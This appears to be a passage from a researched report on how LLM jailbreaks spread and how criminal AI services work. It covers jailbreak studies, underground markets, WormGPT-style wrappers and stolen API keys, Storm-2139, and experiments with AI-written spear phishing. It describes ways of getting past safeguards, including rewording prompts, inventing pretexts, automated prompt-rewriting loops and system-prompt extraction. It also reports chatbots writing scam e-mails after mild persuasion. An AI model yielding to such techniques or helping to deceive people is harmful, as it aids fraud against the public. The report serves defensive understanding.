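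People seem most likely to copy an attack they have seen succeed. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines people who received prompt injections and could then use the same texts against others. Some of the injections leaked an access code, and recipients reused these 8.8 to 10 percentage points more often than comparable texts in circulation, against a base rate of 0.03%. Of the reuse within two weeks, 81% came within a day. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but if jailbreaks are copied in the same way, a working one could spread much faster than the 23-day average of 2023.

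Sharing jailbreaks has not made ordinary users much more sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts, including those from specialist communities, were not significantly more complex than normal conversations, and this did not change over time. Over the same period, the models' replies became less toxic.

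### Why many prompts soon stop working

Shen and colleagues also measured how quickly shared jailbreaks lose their effect. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and combined each one with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked every question five times, for a total of 107,250 tests per model. An answer counted only if it addressed the question. They then repeated the tests on later versions of GPT-3.5, and did the same with 129 prompts from the smaller groups.

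| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The 41% success rate without any jailbreak comes largely from subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, where the model usually answered despite the policy's restrictions. Questions about illegal activity better show what jailbreaks added. The March version answered 5% of these when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. The results for GPT-4 were similar. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models, even though the oldest had been publicly available online for over 240 days.

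OpenAI's update of 6 November 2023 cut the success rates of 71% of the prompts from the large groups to below 10%. The success rate without a jailbreak hardly changed, so the model had not become stricter about the subjects themselves. When Shen and colleagues used the failed prompts to ask harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, the new version still refused. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreaks.

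Developers can read public forums as easily as attackers can, so they can collect the popular prompts and train a model or filter to recognise them. A prompt that worked the day before will then fail. Less common prompts are harder for developers to find, and three from the small groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the update.

Defences that recognise known prompts are fragile, though. Changing a tenth of the words in the best prompts raised the highest success rate from 48% back to 86%, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original. These results apply to a safeguard from 2023, and small wording changes are much less likely to defeat Anthropic's newer classifiers.

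### Can people without expertise write a jailbreak?

Most people who shared jailbreak prompts in 2023 did so only once, which doesn't show how much skill it took to write one. Yu and colleagues recruited 92 ChatGPT users and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking out of 10. They classed the half who rated themselves between 1 and 5 as novices and the other half as experts. Each participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with no example jailbreaks to read beforehand and no limit on attempts. The researchers scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

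Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, as did 11 of the 46 experts. The model refused all of them. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, which also failed. The novices who succeeded had invented a pretext. Their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, who mostly imitated published jailbreaks, and they found a kind of pretext that Yu and colleagues had not seen in their 448 prompts. Each person who used it got at least one detailed answer.

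Experts were still more likely than novices to get detailed answers and to succeed several times, and some novices never succeeded. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help with drafting, but this made no statistically significant difference. Yu and colleagues got better results with a program in which one model repeatedly rewrote failed prompts from the study and another rated the answers. It turned 729 of 766 failures into successes within 100 rounds, so someone who has such a tool doesn't need to be good at writing jailbreaks.

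The study shows that people with no special training could jailbreak the version of ChatGPT available at the time, but on an easy subject. Models refused misinformation requests least often in the same researchers' tests of shared prompts. The participants were young, with 64% under 26, and they rated their own expertise. These results don't suggest that a novice could get help with a weapon from a current model.

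### Who takes part

Hobbyists are probably the largest group. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, 28% said they had deliberately jailbroken one. They wanted to explore its limits, entertain themselves or get information it had refused to give. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have bypassed only minor restrictions, such as a refusal to tell a rude joke.

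Researchers who study the forums also spread jailbreaks by publishing the ones they collect. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and other companies, but they also released their collection, with plans to update it twice a year. Yu and colleagues published theirs too. These collections let developers test their safeguards against attacks that people really use, but they also give attackers a set of jailbreaks that is better organized than any forum.

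Other people want content that the developer has banned. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines two online communities that share ways of making sexual images of real people without their consent. Members of a thread on the message board 4chan exchanged altered models that anyone could download, along with jailbroken general-purpose ones. The most active members were those who made images and those who taught others how to make them. When the thread reaches its limit on posts, the group opens another. On Reddit, most of the sharing came from people promoting commercial "nudification" apps.

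Platforms have sometimes shut these communities down. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). At about the same time, X made jailbreaking punishable under its rules. Reddit's ban removed a large public archive but probably did less to reduce sharing, because users had moved between platforms before.

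### Criminal forums and Telegram in 2026

Criminals trade jailbreaks in some of the same places as hobbyists. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the security company Bitsight found jailbreak activity on forums and in GitHub code repositories, Telegram channels, direct messages and marketplace-style conversations (Stevens, *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*). Telegram is a messaging app on which one account can broadcast to a large audience. Another security company, Flashpoint, found in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* that offers of AI for cybercrime in mid-2026 were concentrated on messaging platforms such as Telegram, followed by Reddit, GitHub and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Telegram was still the main source of such advertisements in Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* for October.

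Many of the early prompts were unverified and often failed, and some are still online. Stevens describes a post on a criminal forum that has offered a free ChatGPT jailbreak since 2023. If the text is unchanged, the jailbreak has probably been useless for years.

More ambitious users have moved from single prompts to what Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* calls a repeatable workflow. They combine ways of disguising a request with software that tries it on several models and retries after a refusal. This makes sense as a response to updates like the one in November 2023, since a process that keeps producing new wordings can continue after any one of them stops working. Bitsight also reports growing interest in private prompts, which developers are less likely to see.

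The Russian security company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts about AI for *Dark AI* (2026). The posts came from underground forums and Telegram channels, according to the company's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026). More than 77% were about ways around the restrictions on public models, another 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack.

Discussion of jailbreaks surged in December 2025 and January 2026. BI.ZONE attributes this to new models released in the preceding weeks, including Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each release can make old jailbreaks obsolete and gives people a new model to jailbreak.

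BI.ZONE reported in June 2026 that forum members posted ready-made prompts with step-by-step instructions, which appealed to people with few technical skills. The code these prompts produced was usually faulty and wouldn't run, although a skilled programmer could assemble a working program from the pieces. A jailbreak can make a model comply and still give a novice nothing usable. Stronger models may write code that needs less repair.

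The 77% is a share of conversation, so a question about a jailbreak counts as much as a working jailbreak. The sample also leaves out anyone who doesn't post. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that some criminals may avoid the forums and experiment alone.

Sophos, also a security company, found that much of the exchange is advice. Posters who describe themselves as experienced share templates, examples and lessons, and beginners ask how to set up and use the tools. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or team up with AI specialists, including prompt engineers, who are skilled at wording requests to a model. ReliaQuest reports that the underground market includes jailbreak prompts, discounted accounts, community-made lists of uncensored models and specialists for hire. Some forum members, especially those who write malware by hand, are sceptical of AI or fear that it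 will take their work.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking actor had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

### The claims about Claude Fable 5

On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 was released, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and bypassed it, and to have got past restrictions on information security. The user posted the jailbreak file with a demonstration and an explanation, but outsiders could not easily check the claim. On another forum, somebody asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on the new models, and mentioned that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. The day before the release, a Telegram user had claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model.

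These posts appear in the *Flash Report* by ZeroFox, a company that monitors such forums. On Telegram, ZeroFox found offers of jailbreaks for older Claude models but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It does not report testing the file, and it warns that it cannot always verify the information it relies on. Its report is good evidence that somebody claimed a jailbreak within a day of release and gave away a file, but little evidence that the file worked.

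The poster's demonstration doesn't settle the matter either, because posters choose what to show. Sophos notes that forum members often use claims about AI to attract attention and appear skilled, though it did not validate the capabilities they advertised. Fable 5's design makes such claims even harder to judge. Its classifiers are separate from the system prompt, so someone could extract and override every instruction in that prompt and the classifiers would still apply. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so an impressive answer to a security question may have come from that model, which was already on sale, and a screenshot may not show which model answered.

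On 30 June, Anthropic said that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then were minor. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and it did not say whether it had assessed the forum file.

Anthropic has proposed four criteria for scoring the severity of a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
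- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it

The forum post would score high on the last of these, since anyone with forum access could take the file, but it reveals little about the other three. To find out, someone would have to run the jailbreak repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks, confirm which model answered, and compare the results with what weaker models provide without a jailbreak.

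## What do sellers of criminal AI services provide?

People who don't want to search for a working jailbreak can buy one, or rent a model that doesn't need one. Sellers have advertised such services on criminal forums and Telegram since 2023, often under names ending in "GPT". Very few of them seem to have trained their own model. They mostly sell access to other people's models, in four forms: wrapper services around mainstream models, uncensored open-weight models under new names, collections of jailbreak prompts, and stolen or resold accounts and API keys.

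### WormGPT

WormGPT was the first of these services to become famous, and it lasted only a few months. Its developer began work in February 2023 and released it publicly in June, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks. The developer used the name "Last" on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum where people trade hacking tools, and promised an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Access cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

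WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI released for public download in 2021. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, while GPT-3, the OpenAI model it imitates, has 175 billion. In August 2023, the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2023) identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Portugal. In an interview, Morais said that a very large training data set distinguished WormGPT, though there is only his word for this. He also said that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference" from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak.

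A test by the security company SlashNext did a lot for WormGPT's reputation. In July 2023 SlashNext asked it for an e-mail that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". By August, Morais was trying to present the service as uncensored rather than criminal, and had begun blocking requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects. The project shut down on 8 August, the day the Krebs article appeared, and its developers blamed media attention.

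Morais put the number of paying customers at about 200. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments worth $28,325 to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The payments ran from 20 July to 12 September 2023, so some customers were still paying a month after the announced closure. The researchers paid through a WormGPT website but never received access, and forum users complained of the same thing. It isn't clear whether the original developers or an impostor took that money.

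### What researchers got when they bought these services

Lin and colleagues made the first systematic study of this market, covering 212 "mallas" (malicious LLM applications). Only 14 were commercial products, which the researchers found among 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. The other 198 were chatbots that people had set up for similar purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, public sites where users build chatbots on other companies' models.

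The researchers' university approved rules for the purchases, such as asking every seller for a free sample first. The researchers paid for ten services, but the sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT never gave them access. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. They got working copies of nine services, two of them free.

Lin and colleagues looked for the models the sellers were using by reading the source code where they had it and monitoring the traffic between the service and their own computers. For three services, they also trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers, with about 87% accuracy. They identified eight models across the services and chatbots. Four came from OpenAI, two came from Anthropic, and two were uncensored open-weight models that anyone could download. Of the 198 chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5.

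They then took 31 harmful requests from the sellers' own advertisements and sent each one to every service three times. In the table below, code counts as "compiled" if standard tools could process it without errors, whether or not it did what the customer wanted. E-mails had to pass a readability formula, and web pages had to run in a browser. The percentages are shares of all replies to that kind of request.

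| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Readable phishing e-mails | Working phishing pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
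| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | None supplied, prompts only | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (inferred) | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | None supplied, prompts only | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price did not reliably indicate quality. Evil-GPT cost $10 and outperformed BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, on every measure. Lin and colleagues classify BadGPT's model as censored, so its customers may have been paying for little more than ordinary GPT-3.5. EscapeGPT appears to have used the same model with a jailbreak, and it did far better than BadGPT.

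Two security professionals examined 30 programs from these services, all of which had compiled and got past virus scanners, and judged 26 of them malicious. But when the services wrote 50 programs to attack one of two publicly documented flaws, none worked. Only 22 compiled, and most of those did something irrelevant, such as printing a description of the flaw.

The services' phishing e-mails were also less convincing than phishing e-mails from before GPT-3.5. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' e-mails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. The survey left out sender addresses and links, which people often use to judge a message, so the figures are better for comparing the two kinds of e-mail than for predicting how many recipients would fall for either.

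By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had stopped working when OpenAI retired the two Davinci models on 4 January, and the websites of BadGPT and EscapeGPT had closed. All the models in the study are now obsolete, so its quality scores are out of date. However, later investigations have found sellers operating in much the same way.

### Wrapper services

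A customer of a criminal wrapper service gets a chat window or a Telegram bot. It works like the travel firm's chatbot, except that the seller's added instructions are meant to stop the model from refusing.

After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers took over its name. Simonovich gained access to two of the newer versions, advertised on BreachForums, another hacking forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. When asked, both wrote a phishing e-mail and a script for stealing Windows passwords. Simonovich then got the February version to reveal its system prompt, which identified the model as Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The system prompt is better evidence than a model's own answer about what it is, which can easily be wrong. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, according to its article *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok,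 Mixtral*.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, and buyers could also get the source code. On request it wrote a ransom note and a script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer. Its developers would not say whether they had trained a model or were jailbreaking someone else's. If they were jailbreaking another company's model, that company could cut off access, even for buyers who had paid for a lifetime. According to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said that much of the malware from such tools is still detectable and less advanced than code from some recent AI-assisted attacks.

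Some sellers lie about where the model runs. Xanthorox costs $300 a month, and its operator advertises an uncensored model running on private computers. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong evidence that Xanthorox sends requests to one or more mainstream models, such as Google's Gemini, and hides where the requests come from. They also consider it more powerful than any uncensored model a customer could download. If they are right, customers get a better model than advertised but much less privacy, since a large company may be keeping a record of their requests.

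KawaiiGPT's creator also claims to have a custom model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the tool relies on commercial models, including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. KawaiiGPT is free, and Unit 42 often had it running in less than five minutes, so a basic paid wrapper seems to offer little beyond convenience.

A seller needs very little money to set up a wrapper. Trim, the Russian-speaking actor who built a hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models, claimed to have bought a Claude API key from a Telegram reseller for $4. Mascellino, reporting on research by Cato Networks, writes that Trim posted a jailbreak tutorial on 31 March 2026 and returned on 21 June with a product, AI Pentest Checker. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model GLM-5 with 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim advertised that the tool could check a website for weaknesses and deliver a PDF report in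 under ten minutes, and offered free access to the first 50 testers. These claims come from Trim's forum posts, and Mascellino does not mention any test of the tool.

Wrappers depend on a model developer that doesn't want criminal customers. If the developer cancels the seller's key or blocks the jailbreak, the service can stop for every customer at once. The seller then needs a new key or jailbreak, but may prefer to keep the subscription money and start again under another name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes many of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services. FraudGPT has lasted longer, although Rapid7 says it too has become a basic wrapper.

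### Uncensored models under new names

Other sellers run an uncensored model on a server and rent out access. The original developer can't cut the service off, and the customer doesn't have to worry about an update breaking a jailbreak.

The other WormGPT that Simonovich examined, from October 2024, probably belongs here. It had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Its system prompt included an instruction not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", and Simonovich concluded with high confidence that it ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The bot's answers also included details of Mixtral's design, but these were public, so they are weaker evidence. Simonovich thought the seller had probably trained the model further on criminal material, which is much harder for an outsider to establish.

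A more recent example is Luciferus, which a user of the Exploit forum advertised on 24 August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claimed that it used a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify the model's size or any of the seller's claims about performance and privacy. Sophos thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

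The price of Luciferus is uncertain. Its forum advertisement offered three subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while its website listed three with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Only the advertisement offered a private model trained on the customer's own data.

Sophos tried the cheapest version of Luciferus once. It asked for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an intruder control someone else's computer, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. This supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers requests for malware, but the researchers did not run the code, so the test does not show whether it works.

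The public evidence about MessiahGPT is mostly advertising. The security company Trellix found that its sellers market it to criminals as an uncensored service and promise help with ransomware, phishing kits, other malware and exploiting breaches (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). These advertisements are evidence of what sellers think criminals want, but they don't establish what the product can do.

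Customers of these services give up some quality, though less than before, because open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that criminals increasingly prefer open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral anyway, because they are more predictable and can run privately. A buyer who has a suitable computer and can follow instructions may therefore be paying a monthly fee for a model they could download for free.

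Ciancaglini and Sancho saw no models in 2025 that criminals had built themselves and ran on their own equipment. Most criminals lack the computing power, data and expertise to train a competitive model, and they can exploit other companies' investment instead. One group using the WormGPT name claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new model. Ciancaglini and Sancho were still checking the claim and suspected that it might be another deception.

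### Prompt collections

The simplest product is one or more jailbreak prompts, sometimes with instructions, which the customer pastes into a chatbot they have to find themselves. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were sold this way in 2023, and each cost ten of the tokens that Hack Forums members use among themselves. They gave some of the worst results in Lin and colleagues' tests. Both were still available in March 2024, probably because a prompt needs no server, but a prompt can remain available after it stops working.

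A developer's update can suddenly make a prompt useless, as happened to many of the free ones in November 2023. Buyers may also be paying for something already public. Lin and colleagues recovered part of EscapeGPT's hidden instructions, which resembled a prompt on the free website JailbreakChat. They also found that public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services.

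Prompt sellers also have trouble protecting their product. Creators had hidden the prompts of 55 of the 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, and Lin and colleagues extracted 54 of them. A customer who extracts a wrapper service's prompt can give it away or resell it.

### Accounts and API keys

Some sellers provide a login to a mainstream AI service or an API key. If it is stolen, the owner is billed for the buyer's use and may be blamed for it. The owner may also lose data, because a company's AI account can contain source code, legal drafts and customer records. Rapid7 considers the sale of such access an overlooked part of the market and says that free tools and stolen access are often the default for criminals who don't want to spend much.

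An ordinary account keeps the model's safeguards, so the buyer still needs a jailbreak for many requests. In 2026 some buyers therefore began asking for accounts in the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that place fewer restrictions on vetted security specialists. In a forum thread that ReliaQuest describes, one user argued that such access to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 was more useful than Fable 5, because even the most capable model is no help if it refuses. Another claimed to have paid $500 for an account.

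A seller soon offered these accounts for $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. The same person advertised official API keys for several companies' models at 80% off. ReliaQuest couldn't verify any of this. The rising price is only the seller's claim, but several users asked how to get such accounts, so the demand seems real. By comparison, ReliaQuest found a WormGPT copycat for $15 or $50 a month, which suggests that buyers may value a better model with official permission much more than a criminal brand.

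A stolen credential stops working when the owner notices the bill or the provider detects unusual use and cancels it. A buyer can't easily tell how many others have bought the same key, or complain if it stops working the next day.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of this trade is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, including DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected some customers' credentials that were exposed on the public internet, used them to get into the accounts, altered what the services would do and resold access.

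Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and supplied it to customers, and users. Providers often sold different levels of service at different prices. The network also gave customers detailed instructions for making forbidden images. The software included a relay that stood between the customer and the AI service and supplied the stolen key, so the customer didn't need an account. Some versions of the relay also worked with Google's cloud and other companies' AI services.

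Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated "thousands of harmful images", including misogynistic images and sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. OpenAI had removed the most explicit material from DALL-E's training data and filtered requests, and Microsoft had added its own protections. The complaint says that the defendants used stolen keys to get in and technical means to get around these safeguards. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them.

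Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case under 19 December, before Judge Michael S. Nachmanoff. Microsoft brought claims under computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, and asked for damages and an order to stop the scheme. The stolen keys probably made the case easier to bring, since breaking into a customer's account can be unlawful regardless of what images the intruder requests.

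The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people on the network's channels speculated about who the defendants were and began blaming one another. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others e-mailed the lawyers to accuse fellow members. One message described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but it came from an informant whose motives are unknown.

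On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but remains free to sue again. Of the seven users still listed under aliases or numbers, Microsoft accused four of making abusive images. The other three allegedly used the stolen access but produced nothing that broke Microsoft's rules.

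Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. No final judgment has been publicly reported, so Microsoft's claims about what the defendants did remain allegations. The seizure disrupted the service, and Microsoft takes the quarrels that followed as a sign that the lawsuit deterred members. But the quarrels could equally mean that members feared being identified and would carry on under new names. The defendants had also kept some of their software on code-sharing sites, where others may have copied it.

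## What deceptive content have attackers produced?

Storm-2139's customers needed stolen keys and special software to make their images. Most people who deceive others with AI need far less, and often they don't need a jailbreak. A model won't necessarily refuse to write a delivery notice, a conference invitation or a manager's request for a payment, because these read the same whether or not the sender is honest.

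### Phishing messages

Spear phishing, the most effective kind of phishing, uses e-mails tailored to one recipient. Before LLMs, this was slow because somebody had to research each target and write each e-mail. An LLM can do both for a few cents. It can also write in languages the attacker doesn't speak and word every message differently, which makes it harder for spam filters to match the messages to known text.

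The most quoted experiment comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing e-mails. The researchers did not tell them that the messages would imitate phishing or that clicks would be recorded.

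The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. The control group received an ordinary spam message, which the researchers had toned down until e-mail programs stopped blocking it. Another group received a message, written by human experts, that offered places on research projects. For the other two groups, GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an e-mail to fit it. For one of these groups, a person could correct the profile or the e-mail before the software sent it.

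In the control group, 12% clicked the link. The experts' message and the fully automated ones each got 54% of recipients to click, and the automated ones with human corrections got 56%. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets, and described the wrong person for 4%. Doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per target, while the software cost about four cents per e-mail.

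With groups this small, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 70%. The comparison with experts is also limited, because the experts wrote one message for their whole group. The software matched a well-made mass e-mail to students and researchers, but it was not tested against an expert who had studied each target. However, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up. If some of the others never opened their e-mail, the rates among people who saw the messages were higher.

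Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues asked for a "phishing email" but complied when they asked for an "email". The models never refused to research the targets. Dropping the word "phishing" barely counts as a jailbreak, since a model should write an email for nearly everyone who asks. The researchers point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention, so stricter refusals would also block honest users.

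These figures come from a study of 101 people, and Microsoft has repeated them. It quotes a 54% click rate for automated phishing, 4.5 times the ordinary rate, which matches the experiment's 54% and 12%. Microsoft (2025) also repeats in its *Digital Defense Report* that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and credits the same paper. That number comes from an economic model, not from criminals' observed profits. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates from the same participants, so it isn't a replication.

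### A test on 7,741 employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues later carried out a much larger test with the Technical University of Braunschweig, which already ran phishing exercises for its staff (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). They started with only e-mail addresses. For each one, their software read the first five search results, and open-weight models running on the researchers' own computers wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender and composed a message.

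About half of the 7,741 employees had no public information linked to their address and received only generic messages. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote to 100 employees by hand, allowing five minutes of research and two minutes of writing for each.

| Type of message | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
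| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

AI made no significant difference to generic phishing. Personalisation did, at about three cents per e-mail, and the paper's headline is that it almost tripled the click rate. Some of that gap comes from who received which message. The researchers also sent generic e-mails to small groups of people who did have public information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group. Averaging those groups gives roughly 6%. Among comparable people, then, personalisation raised the rate by a factor of less than two. (The 10.0% is also a share of messages sent, whereas the other rates are shares of messages delivered. On that basis it would be 10.4%.)

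The human author did more than twice as well as the software, whereas Heiding and colleagues found that the two did equally well. Both results can be right, because Czybik and colleagues used smaller models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their human author tailored every message. Of the employees with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked, compared with over 12% for the rest. The models tended to rephrase a long profile instead of using its details, and people with a large public presence may also be warier.

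The rates don't transfer directly to real attacks. The university warned staff that an exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates, but it also exempted the messages from its spam filter, an obstacle criminals face. The attacker in this design doesn't need a jailbreak, because nobody monitors a model on a private computer.

Other researchers have not sent tailored messages to real targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cited ethical concerns and instead asked people to rate how suspicious such e-mails looked alongside real phishing messages. These ratings can show that a message is plausible, but people asked to judge an e-mail read it more carefully than people clearing an inbox.

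### The Reuters test

In September 2025, Reuters reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to write scam messages, according to the full investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025). The chatbots mostly refused when the request made clear that the aim was to defraud older people, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext, such as research or a novel.

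The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined to write an e-mail asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when the reporter repeated the request in a new conversation. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, refused at first but complied when the reporter politely asked again. Google said it retrained Gemini after hearing of the results.

The reporters picked the nine most convincing e-mails from several dozen, and Fred Heiding, who had led the 2024 study, sent them to 108 older volunteers in California. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that each volunteer received one to three messages, 268 in all, and that 12 people clicked a link. They made up 11% of the volunteers, but the click rate per message was only about 4.5%. One of them, a retired physician of 85, said he had recently almost lost money to a real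 phishing e-mail.

Choosing the best messages probably raised the click rate, though a criminal would also choose the best ones. The volunteers knew they were in a study about e-mail, which may have lowered the rate. They received no phishing written by people, so the test cannot show that AI made the messages more effective. As a rough comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent their employees millions of test e-mails in 2024 and fooled them 5.8% of the time. The test did show that free chatbots would write messages good enough to fool some older people.

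Heiding and Lermen also put 40 requests to each of six models and had another model judge the answers. Claude and GPT-5 helped least. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style of request. They count every compliance as a jailbreak, but one style asked for a message, such as a grandchild's plea for money, without mentioning any crime. Getting a model to write such a message does not necessarily bypass its safeguards.

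In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI reports banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that were used to support phishing and write scripts. The accounts' activity overlapped with two hacking groups already known to security companies and fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. In at least one case, the address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This is much stronger evidence of a link to a real campaign than the style of an e-mail would be, but it doesn't show how many recipients were fooled.

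### A bulk mailer and one unverified claim

Outsiders rarely see the conversations in which a model agrees to help an attacker, but Talos, Cisco's security research group, obtained some from logs that attackers' AI tools had left on computers. In one set of five sessions, a man built a system for sending bulk e-mail.

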